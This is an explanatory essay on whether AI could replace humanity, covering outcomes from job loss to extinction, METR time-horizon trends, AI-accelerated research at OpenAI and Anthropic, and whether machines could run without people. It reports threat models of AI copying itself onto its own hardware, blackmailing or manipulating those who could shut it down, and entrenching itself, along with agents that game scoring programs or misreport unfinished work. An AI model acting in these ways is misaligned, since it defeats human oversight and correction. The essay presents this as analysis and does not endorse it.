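# Could AI Replace Humanity Soon, and Does Anyone Powerful Want It To?

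## What would it mean for AI to replace humanity?

The replacement of humanity by artificial intelligence (AI) could mean anything from machines taking over paid work to human extinction. People who talk about it often don't say which outcome they mean, or whether they fear it or hope for it. In a post on X reported in early October 2026, Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX, called spreading superintelligence to the stars "a great success condition for a biological bootloader". A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer's main system and then has nothing more to do. Mother Jones' *Elon Musk hopes his new factory will help AI supplant life* (2026) took this to mean AI that "tramples us all". IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Says Humanity Serving as Biological Bootloader for Machine Intelligence* (2026) presented it as a hopeful version of an old warning, and described Musk as still worried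 about AI safety. The warning dates from 2014, when Musk tweeted that he hoped people were "not just the biological boot loader", as Arena Magazine's *The Silicon Man* recounts.

### Some technical terms

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that matches people at most mental work. It could do the job of a lawyer, a programmer or a laboratory scientist about as well as a competent person. Definitions vary, which matters when someone predicts a date for AGI. In *The Three Main Doctrines on the Future of AI*, a 2026 conference paper, Amadori, Behrens and colleagues say the term commonly means AI that can automate most of the tasks people perform. Taken literally, that would include physical work such as laying bricks.

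Superintelligence is AI that is far better than the best humans at nearly all mental tasks. Some writers reserve the term for a system that surpasses all of humanity combined.

Alignment means making an AI system pursue the goals its makers or users intend. It is hard because engineers train a modern AI model on vast numbers of examples and rewards instead of writing its goals into it directly. They then test how the model behaves, but one that behaves well in the tests may behave differently in situations the tests didn't cover. Alignment also doesn't guarantee a good result, because even a perfectly aligned system would do something terrible if its owner wanted it to.

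Recursive self-improvement is AI doing the research that produces better AI, which then does that research better. The pace of AI research now depends on the number of skilled people and the computing power they have. Amadori and colleagues set out the argument for a sudden acceleration: once AI does most of the research, the shortage of skilled people no longer limits progress, and AI might also ease the shortage of computing power by designing faster chips and speeding up their production. Researchers disagree about how quickly this loop would run, since factories would still have to be built. The loop is the main reason to expect superintelligence soon after AGI, perhaps within a few years.

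"Near term" means within about ten years, by 2036.

### Four outcomes

In economic replacement, AI and robots do nearly all paid work, but people still exist and may still govern. In a town where this had happened, machines would drive the buses, keep the accounts, fix the drains and perform surgery. The residents would live on a public income or on shares in the companies that own the machines, and they would elect a mayor who could have the machines switched off.

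Disempowerment means that people survive but no longer decide the course of events. A town might still hold elections while AI systems write its budget, direct its police and bargain with the systems that run neighbouring towns. The mayor would sign documents that nobody can check, and any attempt to return control to people would cut off food and power within days.

Whether AI has replaced humanity is a matter of degree, and depends on how much control people have lost. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. By this definition, people in control can choose and revise their goals, sense what is happening, decide what to do about it and act. They also have enough capacity to deal with obstacles, and the organisations under them work toward roughly the same goals. If a town's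 residents can still want a different budget but can no longer see what is going on or do anything about it, they have lost much of this control.

Under this definition, people can lose control without AI gaining it. If automated trading and delivery systems broke down and left a town's shops empty, the residents would have lost control of their food supply, but no machine would have taken charge of it. Chin and colleagues add that AI far below superintelligence can cause such losses, and that the potential for them has existed for a long time. That is a fair use of the word, but it makes "AI is taking control from us" nearly trivial, since anyone whose bank's software wrongly freezes their account has lost some control. Disempowerment would count as replacement if people in general lost control over the direction of society. Bales, whose 2024 work Chin and colleagues summarise, describes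 three forms of disempowerment, of which only the first looks much like the conquest of science fiction. AI systems might exercise power over people (domination), weaken people's ability to get what they need (incapacitation), or play the main part in settling humanity's future (disenfranchisement).

Extinction means that no biological humans remain. Amadori and colleagues give the example of a superintelligence that captures the Earth's resources and covers the planet's surface with data centres and the equipment to power them. People die out because the land and energy are used for the machines. Extinction could also happen without anything taking humanity's place. For example, someone could use an AI system to help engineer a pandemic that kills everyone, and the data centres would shut down soon afterwards because nobody would be running the power stations.

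Transformation means that humans continue only as beings merged with machines or copied into them. In the usual picture, a scanner records a brain in enough detail for a computer to run it as software. The body dies, and something with that person's memories carries on in a data centre. Philosophers disagree about whether such a copy is the same person, and so about whether anyone has survived. In *“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading*, the philosopher Émile Torres (2026) separates "posthumans" who are extensions of humanity from autonomous AIs that displace it like an invasive species on an island, but treats the wish for either as a wish for human extinction. If every survivor is software, "extinction" is accurate, since no biological humans remain. Transformation still deserves its own name because its supporters see themselves in the successors.

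Torres also distinguishes people who want posthumans to live alongside ordinary humans from people who want posthumans to supplant them, and argues that coexistence would not last because ordinary humans would be useless to the posthumans and would use up resources. This is a guess about the motives of beings that don't yet exist. It has some force if they are indifferent to us, but less if they are our friends and descendants, as the plan supposes.

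These outcomes can happen separately, although a few writers treat them as stages in a sequence. People could lose their work to AI without losing power. Pensioners and landlords do no paid work but keep their votes and property, and a whole population living off machine labour might do the same. A population that lost power could still survive, since people can live under somebody else's rule for centuries. The outcomes also need not happen in that order. AI systems could gain command of an army while people still did most of the work, and a pathogen could kill everyone while employment was full and before anyone had copied a human mind.

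Amadori and colleagues, who work at ControlAI and Conjecture in London, sort experts' published views into three "doctrines". Holders of the replacement doctrine expect AI to take over some or most human tasks while states and markets stay recognisable and people still take part, if only as owners and consumers. "Replacement" here means economic replacement, in whole or in part, which is narrower than what people usually mean by AI replacing humanity. Holders of the extinction doctrine expect humanity to lose control of superintelligence and then die out or permanently lose its power. Holders of the dominance doctrine expect the first state or company with superintelligence to gain an overwhelming military and economic advantage over all others. The dominance and extinction camps largely agree about how fast and how far AI will develop, but disagree about whether its operators can keep it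 under control.

The dominance doctrine raises the possibility that nearly everyone on Earth could lose power to a small group of people who control the AI. Chin and colleagues stress that control is always relative to somebody, so most of humanity would be disempowered in this case. But humans would still be making the decisions, and it would be odd to say that AI had replaced them.

Amadori and colleagues use one label for both extinction and permanent disempowerment because they consider the two similarly grave and irreversible. That is reasonable for deciding how much to worry, but the label is too coarse for estimating how likely each outcome is. Much more has to go wrong for humans to go extinct while machines carry on than for humans to be permanently disempowered.

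### Four attitudes

Speakers can also differ in what they think of the outcome they have in mind. Four invented sentences illustrate the main possibilities.

- Predicting: "Machines will be running the world by 2036, and I would stop it if I knew how."
- Accepting: "I don't like it, but somebody is going to build this, so it may as well be us."
- Welcoming: "If better minds than ours inherit the Earth I'll be glad, even if none of us is there to see it."
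- Working for it: "I put my money into this laboratory because its machines will one day take our place."

People can predict that AI will replace humanity without wanting it to. The chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed a 2023 statement, which Amadori and colleagues quote, that called for reducing the risk of extinction from AI and ranked it with pandemics and nuclear war. Their signatures are evidence that they thought extinction was possible, but not that they would welcome it. People can also accept the prospect while dreading it. Musk told The Economist that people may not remain in charge once AI far surpasses them and that nobody can realistically stop the technology, according to Teslarati's *Elon Musk explains what happens when AI outsmarts all of us*. In the same interview, he spoke of his terror. The thinkers whom others call successionists do welcome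 replacement. They hold that AI should, or rightly may, take humanity's place.

The hardest distinction to draw is between working for an outcome and risking it. An engineer might believe that AI has a one in ten chance of killing everyone and build it anyway, for the money or for the medicines it may discover. She isn't aiming for extinction, and she would have every reason to take a safer route to the same money and medicines, while someone working for extinction would not. She may deserve as much blame as that person, but for recklessness. Her own estimate of the danger is strong evidence of recklessness, but showing that someone wants humanity gone requires evidence about their aims.

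A person's attitude can also depend on the outcome. Many people would enjoy a world without jobs but dread one without people. With four outcomes and four attitudes, someone who talks about AI replacing us could be expressing any of sixteen positions, not counting views on when it would happen.

### What extinction with machines carrying on would require

For people to die out while machines continued, several conditions would have to hold together.

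To replace humanity, AI would need enough mental ability to do without human minds. It would have to run power grids, mines and factories, diagnose faults nobody had seen before, and plan years ahead. Software is easy to copy, so a very large number of systems about as able as a good engineer might manage this without superintelligence. If people resisted, AI would need to be more capable, because it would also have to outplan them.

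The machines would also need to power, repair and reproduce their own hardware without people. Data centres today depend on technicians to replace failed parts, crews to keep the grid running, and a steady supply of chips. Mother Jones notes that one Taiwanese company, TSMC, dominates the manufacture of the most advanced AI chips. By the time the last person died, the machines would need either full self-sufficiency or enough robots and spare parts to build what they still lacked. Otherwise they would keep running only until the spare parts ran out.

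For AI to replace humanity, people would have to be unable or unwilling to stop it. Amadori and colleagues list ways researchers have proposed this could happen. An AI system might copy itself onto hardware it controls, manipulate or blackmail the people who could shut it down, or become so deeply embedded in power supply and administration that nobody dared switch it off. Unwillingness alone can be enough, since a general who distrusts his own AI system may well leave it running if he expects the enemy to use one.

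Even if AI could do without people, something would still have to cause all of their deaths. The best-known candidate is misaligned goals. The argument is that most goals are easier to reach with more energy, materials and computing power, so a superintelligence with goals of its own would eventually divert resources that people need to live, even if it had no malice toward them. Another candidate is competition. Companies and states that each hand more decisions to machines for fear of falling behind might together leave people with no control over land or food, though none of them intended it. The cause could also be a deliberate choice. Someone in command of powerful AI could order the killing, or a society could give AI lasting authority and then be unable to take it back.

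These conditions are linked. A system far more intelligent than any person would be better at both designing robots and evading its overseers, so a forecaster who estimated each condition separately and multiplied the results would probably underestimate the risk. Treating evidence for one condition as evidence for all of them would be the opposite mistake. A high score on a mathematics test is evidence of mental ability, but it is hardly any evidence that a robot can rebuild an electrical substation.

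Other outcomes do not require all of this. Extinction in which the machines also stop running does not require them to be self-sufficient, as the pandemic case shows. Neither does disempowerment, because people could keep mining copper and replacing hard drives while machines made the decisions, or while nobody did. If Chin and colleagues are right, disempowerment does not require superintelligence either. It does require people to be unable or unwilling to take their power back.

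Economic replacement could happen without misaligned AI or any failure to prevent it, because voters might want it and the ordinary wish to cut costs would drive it. Yet it would place heavy demands on hardware, far heavier than automating office work alone would. Robots that did nearly all paid work would do nearly all the work in mines, power stations and chip factories, which would make them close to self-sufficient. They would still depend on people, though, if machines could not replace a few thousand specialists.

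Transformation is the only outcome that requires a way to copy a mind or join it to a machine without losing the person. According to Torres, its supporters are counting on an aligned superintelligence to provide this technology. They see misalignment as the obstacle, since a superintelligence with other goals would have no reason to help people transform.

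## How much human mental work can AI do, and how fast is that changing?

By late 2026, AI models could complete some software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or two, but they failed about half of the longest ones. They were weaker at deciding what work was worth doing. The standard tests also leave out much of the mental work that machines would have to do to keep running without people. The case for expecting AI to do such work within ten years therefore rests mainly on how fast it is improving.

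### How METR measures a time horizon

The most widely cited measure of that speed comes from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests AI models. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the measure and defines a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task, in human working time, that the model has a 50% chance of completing. For example, a model with a two-hour horizon has a 50% chance of completing a task that takes a skilled person two hours. The model usually finishes several times faster than the person.

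METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that, to find the horizon, METR first times professionals as they attempt the tasks as quickly as they can. It hires people in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average. For most tasks, the length is the geometric mean of the successful times, which is less distorted by one very slow attempt than an ordinary average. The model then attempts each task six times, with tools for writing and running code, and a program scores the results. METR's staff check suspicious runs, because models sometimes satisfy the scoring program without doing the task.

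METR then fits a logistic curve to the results, using the logarithm of the time humans take, as Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains. For a task of length *t*, the curve gives the chance of success as 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*), where *h* is the 50% horizon, the task length at which the chance is one half, and *b* measures how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is much shorter. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes but an 80% horizon of only 25 minutes, as the forum user tdo (2025) noted from METR's results in *tdko's Shortform*.

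A 50% success rate is an average across tasks, and the rate on individual tasks varies widely. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, lists the main points on METR's chart. GPT-4, released in March 2023, had a horizon of about 4 minutes. OpenAI's o1 reached 40 minutes in December 2024, and GPT-5 reached about 3 hours in August 2025 (METR had by then recalculated its figure with a larger set of tasks). Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February 2026. METR evaluated the next record holder, an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, in March 2026 and put its horizon at 16 hours or more.

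When METR added that model to its chart in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. It was running out of tasks that the model failed, and it needs plenty of them to find the point where a model's success rate falls to half. Most of the tasks behind the original calculation took people eight hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026). The estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was already imprecise, at 12 hours with a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, correctly points out that the tasks were nowhere near exhausted for measuring 80% success, let alone 95%. METR could therefore still have compared the best models by their reliability.

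METR released a harder set of tasks in November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Some would take people far longer than the tasks in the old set, and some are more open-ended. METR found that some abilities were still growing exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which draws on a report in MIT Technology Review.

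### Extending the trend to a year's work

A full working year is about 2,000 hours, or 125 times as long as 16 hours. Getting there would take almost exactly seven doublings, so the date depends on how long each doubling takes.

| Doubling time | Basis | Seven doublings | Date, counting from March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 89 days | METR's January 2026 estimate for models since 2024 | About 20 months | November 2027 |
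| 4 months | Pace reported by Newsroom America | 28 months | July 2028 |
| 7 months | Trend since 2019 in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* | 49 months | April 2030 |

Even at the slowest of these rates, AI would succeed at year-long software tasks half the time well before 2036. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reworked METR's analysis to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans, and found that the horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. At four months per doubling, an error that size in the starting point would move the date by only about five months. The doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. ErnestScribbler could not rule out that stronger people attempted the harder tasks, a more troublesome bias because it could make the doubling time wrong too.

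Requiring 80% success instead of 50% also delays the date, but only modestly. GPT-5's two horizons differed by a factor of about 5.5, or two and a half doublings, so a similar gap would add ten months at the four-month pace. A company can make good use of a programming assistant that fails one time in five, but leaving an AI to run a power station would require much higher reliability. Nobody knows how much longer 99% would take. METR says that measuring it would require many more tasks, and very short ones, although it expects a similar trend.

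The trend may also slow down. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recalculated the horizons from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Between 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly any harder. Extending the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Much of the progress between GPT-4 and o1 was in that easier range, so the long-run trend probably overstates how much the earlier models improved. But this can't explain the growth since o1, which was on the harder part of the scale.

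The cost of training could also slow progress. Developers have recently improved their models largely through reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many approaches and the training process rewards those that work. The forum post *metr time horizons now 10x year* predicts that progress will slow in 2026 or 2027, once this training takes up a sizable part of companies' computing budgets, because companies will no longer be able to multiply their spending on it many times over. METR's November results do not yet show a slowdown, but they came early in the period the prediction covers.

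Even if the trend continues and a model reaches a 2,000-hour horizon, it wouldn't necessarily be able to do a professional's job for a year. METR's tasks are self-contained and come with clear instructions, and METR compares the models to a new hire or a freelancer who doesn't know the project. Someone who has worked on the project for years would often finish sooner. The tasks are also mostly in software, and METR expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work.

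Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, argues that the benchmark gives almost no evidence about whether AI will replace knowledge workers. None of the original tasks involved working with or competing against anyone else, and few had scarce resources or penalties for mistakes. METR has found that AI does worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judge the work as a whole instead of relying on an automatic test. These are good reasons not to treat the horizon as a measure of employability. But Witkin goes too far, since a model that could finish a self-contained year-long software project half the time would change a good deal of knowledge work even if it could do nothing else.

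Records of real work show roughly how large the gap is. OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, published in November 2026, estimates how often the company's coding agents (AI systems that write and run code) finish research tasks without human help. In October they succeeded at 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight. That implies they succeed half the time on tasks of perhaps two or three hours, against 16 hours or more on METR's tasks several months earlier. Naam concludes from such data, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, that METR's chart is badly misleading about the present and the future. Naam adds that the length of task OpenAI's agents could complete with 80% success grew much more slowly from June to October than extrapolations from METR's chart predicted.

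Naam is right about the level, but the evidence on the pace is mixed. In March, OpenAI's agents succeeded at only 23% of two-to-four-hour tasks, and by October they were doing better than that on tasks twice as long. Measured at a 23% success rate, the length of task they could handle had more than doubled in seven months. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that researchers may have changed which tasks they gave the agents, so some of the gain may not be real. If the length of real work AI can handle doubles every four months, as it does on METR's tasks, then starting from three hours instead of 16 delays the point at which AI can do year-long tasks by less than a year. A slower pace would make that delay much longer.

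### Is AI speeding up AI research?

Research on AI itself matters more here than other mental work, because faster AI research could speed up everything else. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher several days (Help Net Security, *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*, 2026). The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says Its Team Relies on AI Coding Agents* reports that, at the time of the announcement, people still had to step in on more than half of the jobs that would take a person four to eight hours. OpenAI hopes to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

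OpenAI's researchers find these agents valuable. By October the median researcher was using $2,400 worth of them a day at list prices. When OpenAI asked staff what they would give up to keep the agents for three months, the median answer was 40% of their team's headcount. In a separate poll reported by Infobae, 27 of 28 researchers preferred working with the newest internal model to working with a mid-career engineer who had a model from 2024.

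The agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, but only 25% of the time at writing code for the systems that run finished models. People still came up with most of the important ideas. Researchers who worked on the initial training of GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September, credited people with every core idea. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, some researchers said they had developed ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and one credited it with key insights.

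Heavy use of AI agents doesn't prove that research is going faster. An index that combines many benchmark scores is a more direct measure. iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) reports that, on OpenAI's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, the frontier models it tracks have improved by 16.4 points a year since August 2025. Epoch AI, which publishes the index, puts the rate since late 2024 at 14 points a year. That would be an acceleration of about 17%, but the two figures cover different periods and come from different versions of the index.

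Anthropic appears to be accelerating much more. The company rated its Claude models as "leading" 26% of its AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February, though it used its own models to make the ratings and people still supervised the work. It had also set itself a warning line, the point at which AI speeds up its research enough to make two years of progress in one. In a risk report that August, Anthropic said that it didn't believe its models had reached this line, as Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, recounts. (RSI is recursive self-improvement.)

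Anthropic then let METR examine its internal data for 11 weeks. METR's report, published on November 5, reached a different conclusion. It found that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to extracts quoted in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the AI commentator Zvi. METR judged overall that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast on well-specified tasks, though a true figure of 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised it. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and its best guess was that AI accounted for about 80% of the speed-up. METR also found that Anthropic's public risk report had understated the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research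 group says*.

This is the best outside evidence, because METR had data that no other independent group has published on. METR takes no payment for such work, although AI companies give it free access to their models. But outsiders can check very little of the report, since Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The apparent acceleration also depends heavily on models that Anthropic had not released. Zvi notes that, from the public models alone, one could argue that progress jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise continued at the old rate. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research but said it was hard to tell by how much. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a post in which McCandlish defended the redactions, saying the details would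 help others go faster.

Anthropic staff using the company's most capable internal model reported a much higher figure for their own work, saying they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. The figure comes from informal polls and may be inflated, but it could be accurate even if overall speed only doubled. If 55% of the work went 12 times as fast and the other 45% went no faster, the whole would take about half as long. Even if the 55% took no time at all, the overall speed would be only about 2.2 times the original. Any further speedup would require automating the remaining 45%, which presumably contains the work that is hardest for AI.

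The loop can sustain itself only if each improvement in AI speeds up research enough to bring the next one sooner, even as the easy improvements run out. METR saw no significant bottleneck that would prevent this in the next 12 months, but said that its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times as it learned more and that it might be missing important ones. Zvi writes that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. Anthropic's recent speed-up makes that possible, but it comes from people using AI as an assistant, so it doesn't show how fast research would go if AI also had to supply the ideas.

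In an earlier experiment, METR tested AI agents on research with little human help by asking six models to improve the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Volunteers had already cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two, so the obvious improvements were gone. Each run could spend up to $10,000. The best two models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, made training about 1% and 1.5% faster, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*. METR estimated that people spend about $2,500 for each 1% improvement, and that a human researcher was better value than any of the models once the budget passed a certain amount, at most $3,300. Newer models may well do better, but the experiment shows that an agent that completes many assigned tasks can contribute little once progress depends on finding a new idea.

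### Judgement and whole jobs

This pattern probably arises because reinforcement learning works best where a computer can check the answer, such as a mathematical proof or a program that has to pass tests. It is harder to apply to choosing a research direction, because nobody may know for months whether the choice was good, and people may disagree even then.

METR's November tests included some work of this kind. It asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its researchers found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Zvi reports that newer models have been scoring lower than older ones on Anthropic's benchmark of taste in AI safety research, once the test's designers remove a shortcut. Some scores have fallen below chance. The models could be getting worse at judging research, but Zvi suggests that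 they may simply disagree with the people who wrote the answers. Scores below chance fit his explanation better, since a model with no judgement should do about as well as guessing.

Whole jobs combine these kinds of work with more routine tasks. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met Epoch's standard for its employees, not even Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which had the highest scores on Epoch's index. This is evidence against the idea that the best models could already take over most professional jobs if employers let them. However, Epoch is only one employer, and a model that falls short of its standard can still save its staff a lot of time.

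Researchers at OpenAI describe similar weaknesses in TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*. They say agents plan experiments poorly and sometimes report a task as finished when the work contains mistakes that take a person a long time to correct. One researcher still had better judgement than the agents about which ideas deserved attention, but had no confidence that this would last.

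AI has barely been tested on some kinds of mental work. The tests described here give little evidence of whether it could run an organisation for years, settle a dispute between people who want different things, or handle an emergency in which the first serious mistake is irreversible. Some of this work also depends on physical equipment that people still have to maintain.

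## Could machines keep themselves running without people?

No AI system could keep itself running today, because people mine the raw materials, make the chips and operate the power stations it depends on. If everyone died tomorrow, most data centres would probably stop within days or weeks. Forecasters disagree about whether robots could take over all of these jobs by 2036.

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, defines a self-sufficient AI population as a set of AI systems, along with the chips, industry and robots that support them, that could keep making copies of itself indefinitely if every human suddenly died. To grow, the AI systems could at first make their software more efficient and fit more copies onto the same chips, but eventually they would have to build more hardware. The machinery would also have to be in place before the humans died. An AI that could run a power station wouldn't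 be self-sufficient if people were still running the power stations at that point.

An AI that killed everyone before it could keep itself running would cut off its own electricity, which the research group AI Impacts calls "suicide" for the AI. A system might still do it if it misjudged how much it depended on people or didn't care about its own survival. But an AI that understood this dependence and wanted to survive would have a reason to keep people alive until it no longer needed them.

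### From quartz to a working data centre

An AI chip starts as quartz. Furnaces heat the quartz with carbon to extract silicon, and chemical plants purify the silicon until almost no other atoms remain. Wafer makers then melt it, pull it into a single large crystal and slice that into thin discs. Two Japanese companies, Shin-Etsu and SUMCO, make around half of the world's wafers. The crucibles that hold the molten silicon must also be extremely pure, and much of the quartz for them comes from two companies' mines around Spruce Pine, a small town in North Carolina. Both companies stopped work when a hurricane flooded the area in 2024.

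The wafer goes to a chip factory, or "fab". For the most advanced AI chips, the fab usually belongs to TSMC in Taiwan. A lithography machine projects the circuit pattern onto the wafer with ultraviolet light. Other machines etch the pattern, add material and clean the surface, and the wafer goes through hundreds of such steps over several months. Only ASML, a Dutch company, sells the lithography machines that print the finest patterns, and it depends on the German company Zeiss for their mirrors. Automatic carriers already move wafers around a modern fab, and the staff mostly replace worn parts, clean the machines and work out why a machine has started ruining wafers.

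In the next stage, packaging, TSMC or a contractor cuts up the wafer and mounts each chip beside stacks of fast memory. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make nearly all of this memory. Technicians then install the finished boards in racks and connect them to power, network cables and coolant.

The electricity comes through large transformers, and workers still wind their copper coils partly by hand. Musk told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in February 2026 that the limiting factor for new gas power was the vanes and blades inside the turbines, because casting them is such specialised work.

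All of these companies have suppliers, and the suppliers have suppliers, down to the people who mine the copper. In *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, Cotra debates the question with Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who covers AI and robotics. She guesses that keeping today's AI running takes tens of millions of people. Lee points out that they can't all live in one place. If a chip factory needs a mineral from a mine in Chile, somebody has to be at that mine to do the work its machines can't.

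Much of what these workers know has never been written down. Lee thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared and left the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the fabs. Cotra replies that companies will train AI on this knowledge while the experts are still at work, because automating chip production would be profitable. She adds that a sufficiently intelligent AI could recover whatever was missing by reading and experimenting. Lee doubts that replacing fab workers would be hugely profitable unless it also made the fabs faster or let companies build more of them. Cotra's argument seems stronger here, since AI companies already want more chips than TSMC can make. Her reply about experimenting is weaker, because an AI that had to relearn chipmaking after everyone was gone would be practising on machines it could not easily replace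 while the chips it ran on wore out.

### How long would data centres run unattended?

The electricity would fail long before the chips did. Automatic controls might keep a national grid balanced for some hours, perhaps a few days. But coal plants need deliveries, gas plants need pressure in the pipelines, and when a fault disconnects a line or a generator, the extra load on the others can disconnect them too. Data centres have backup diesel generators, typically with enough fuel for a day or two, so most would lose power within days and nearly all within a few weeks. A site with its own solar panels and batteries, or a direct line from a hydroelectric dam, might run for months until a cooling pump seized or a filter clogged.

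These are rough guesses, because nobody has ever left a national grid without staff. One early fault could black out a continent within hours, but with luck, a site could last for years.

The chips would last much longer. Musk told Patel that AI chips are quite reliable once the operator has removed those that fail early. Even if one in ten of the remaining chips failed each year, half would still work after six and a half years. An AI that expected to be alone could make its supply last longer by switching off most of its chips and keeping them as spares. It would still need robots to repair the cooling and the power supply.

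### The robots that exist now

Factories had a record 5 million industrial robots in 2025, 9% more than the year before, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*. At that rate the number doubles every eight years. Growth is steady, with no sign yet of an explosion. The federation expects factories to install 655,000 more robots in 2026 and 806,000 in 2029, according to CursDeGuvernare's *Peste 5 mil. de roboți industriali activi în fabrici, la nivel global*. Most of the robots now in use are arms bolted to the floor that repeat a narrow set of movements.

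Humanoid robots are far fewer, but their numbers are growing much faster. The research firm Omdia counted roughly 13,000 shipped in 2025 (Ngo, 2026), while another firm, IDC, put the figure at about 18,000 (CGTN, 2026). In the first half of 2026, makers shipped about 19,100, nearly four times as many as a year earlier (TechNode, 2026). The Standard's *Global humanoid robot shipments surge 300pc in H1 led by Agibot* puts the number above 22,000. Chinese companies, led by AgiBot and Unitree, make the great majority.

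Makers took in $440 million for those 18,000 robots in 2025, according to IDC, or an average of about $24,000 each. The average includes small models, and full-size ones cost more. TechNode reports that industrial and commercial uses now account for over 70% of shipments. Research and education are still an important market, though, and Unitree's best-selling model is strongest there, according to Counterpoint Research.

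Shipment counts don't measure how long a robot works before it breaks down, or how much it can do without a remote operator. Both matter more than the price. Lee says a typical prototype might cost a million dollars, run for an hour or two on a charge and need repairs after a few days. A human body can work for decades. In October 2026, Musk listed the problems Tesla still had to solve with its Optimus humanoid, including making sure that the robot doesn't wear out after a month of use (Lambert 2026, *Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem*).

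The number of robots that can be at work depends heavily on how long each one lasts. A factory that built 20,000 robots a week could keep at most about 87,000 in service if each lasted a month, but 5.2 million if each lasted five years.

The robots' abilities are also narrow. Optimus performs well at tasks it has trained for but struggles when something changes slightly, and it can take several days to learn a fairly simple new task, according to Infobae's *Tesla ya fabrica cientos de Optimus a la semana* (2026), which summarises a report in The Information based on sources inside the programme. The robot has trouble moving boxes because they vary in weight and aren't always in the expected place.

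Cotra thinks humanoid robots' brains limit them more than their bodies do. If she is right, better AI could make existing robots far more useful, and progress in mental work would carry over to physical work quite quickly. Lee emphasizes the body more, especially the hand, which has to apply the right force to pick something up without crushing it. Tesla's difficulties support both views. Musk said the company was still working through problems with the AI. When an analyst asked which parts of the design were still changing, a Tesla engineer named the hands and the custom gears, which software alone won't fix.

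### Musk's plans for Optimus

Musk has made the boldest claims about any humanoid robot. In early 2026 he said Optimus would become the first "Von Neumann machine", able to build a civilisation by itself on any viable planet, according to The News International's *Elon Musk*. A Von Neumann machine can make copies of itself from raw materials. Halk TV's *Musk robot ordusu hazırlıyor* quotes him predicting annual production of 10 million units of a future version, Optimus 4, and perhaps 50 to 100 million of Optimus 5.

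His earlier forecasts, which Tangermann (2026) collects in *Tesla Reportedly Can't Get the Hands to Work on Its Optimus Robot*, were much too high. Tesla doesn't publish its output, so the forecasts can only be compared with outside estimates, including Omdia's count for 2025 (Fortune, 2026).

| Date of claim | Musk's claim | Outcome or latest position |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | One or two thousand robots working in Tesla's factories by 2025 | Tesla shipped a few hundred at most in 2025 |
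| January 2025 | Roughly 10,000 built by the end of 2025, many doing useful things | As above |
| October 2026 | 20,000 a week, after at least another year | Several hundred a week in August 2026, mostly for testing and collecting data |

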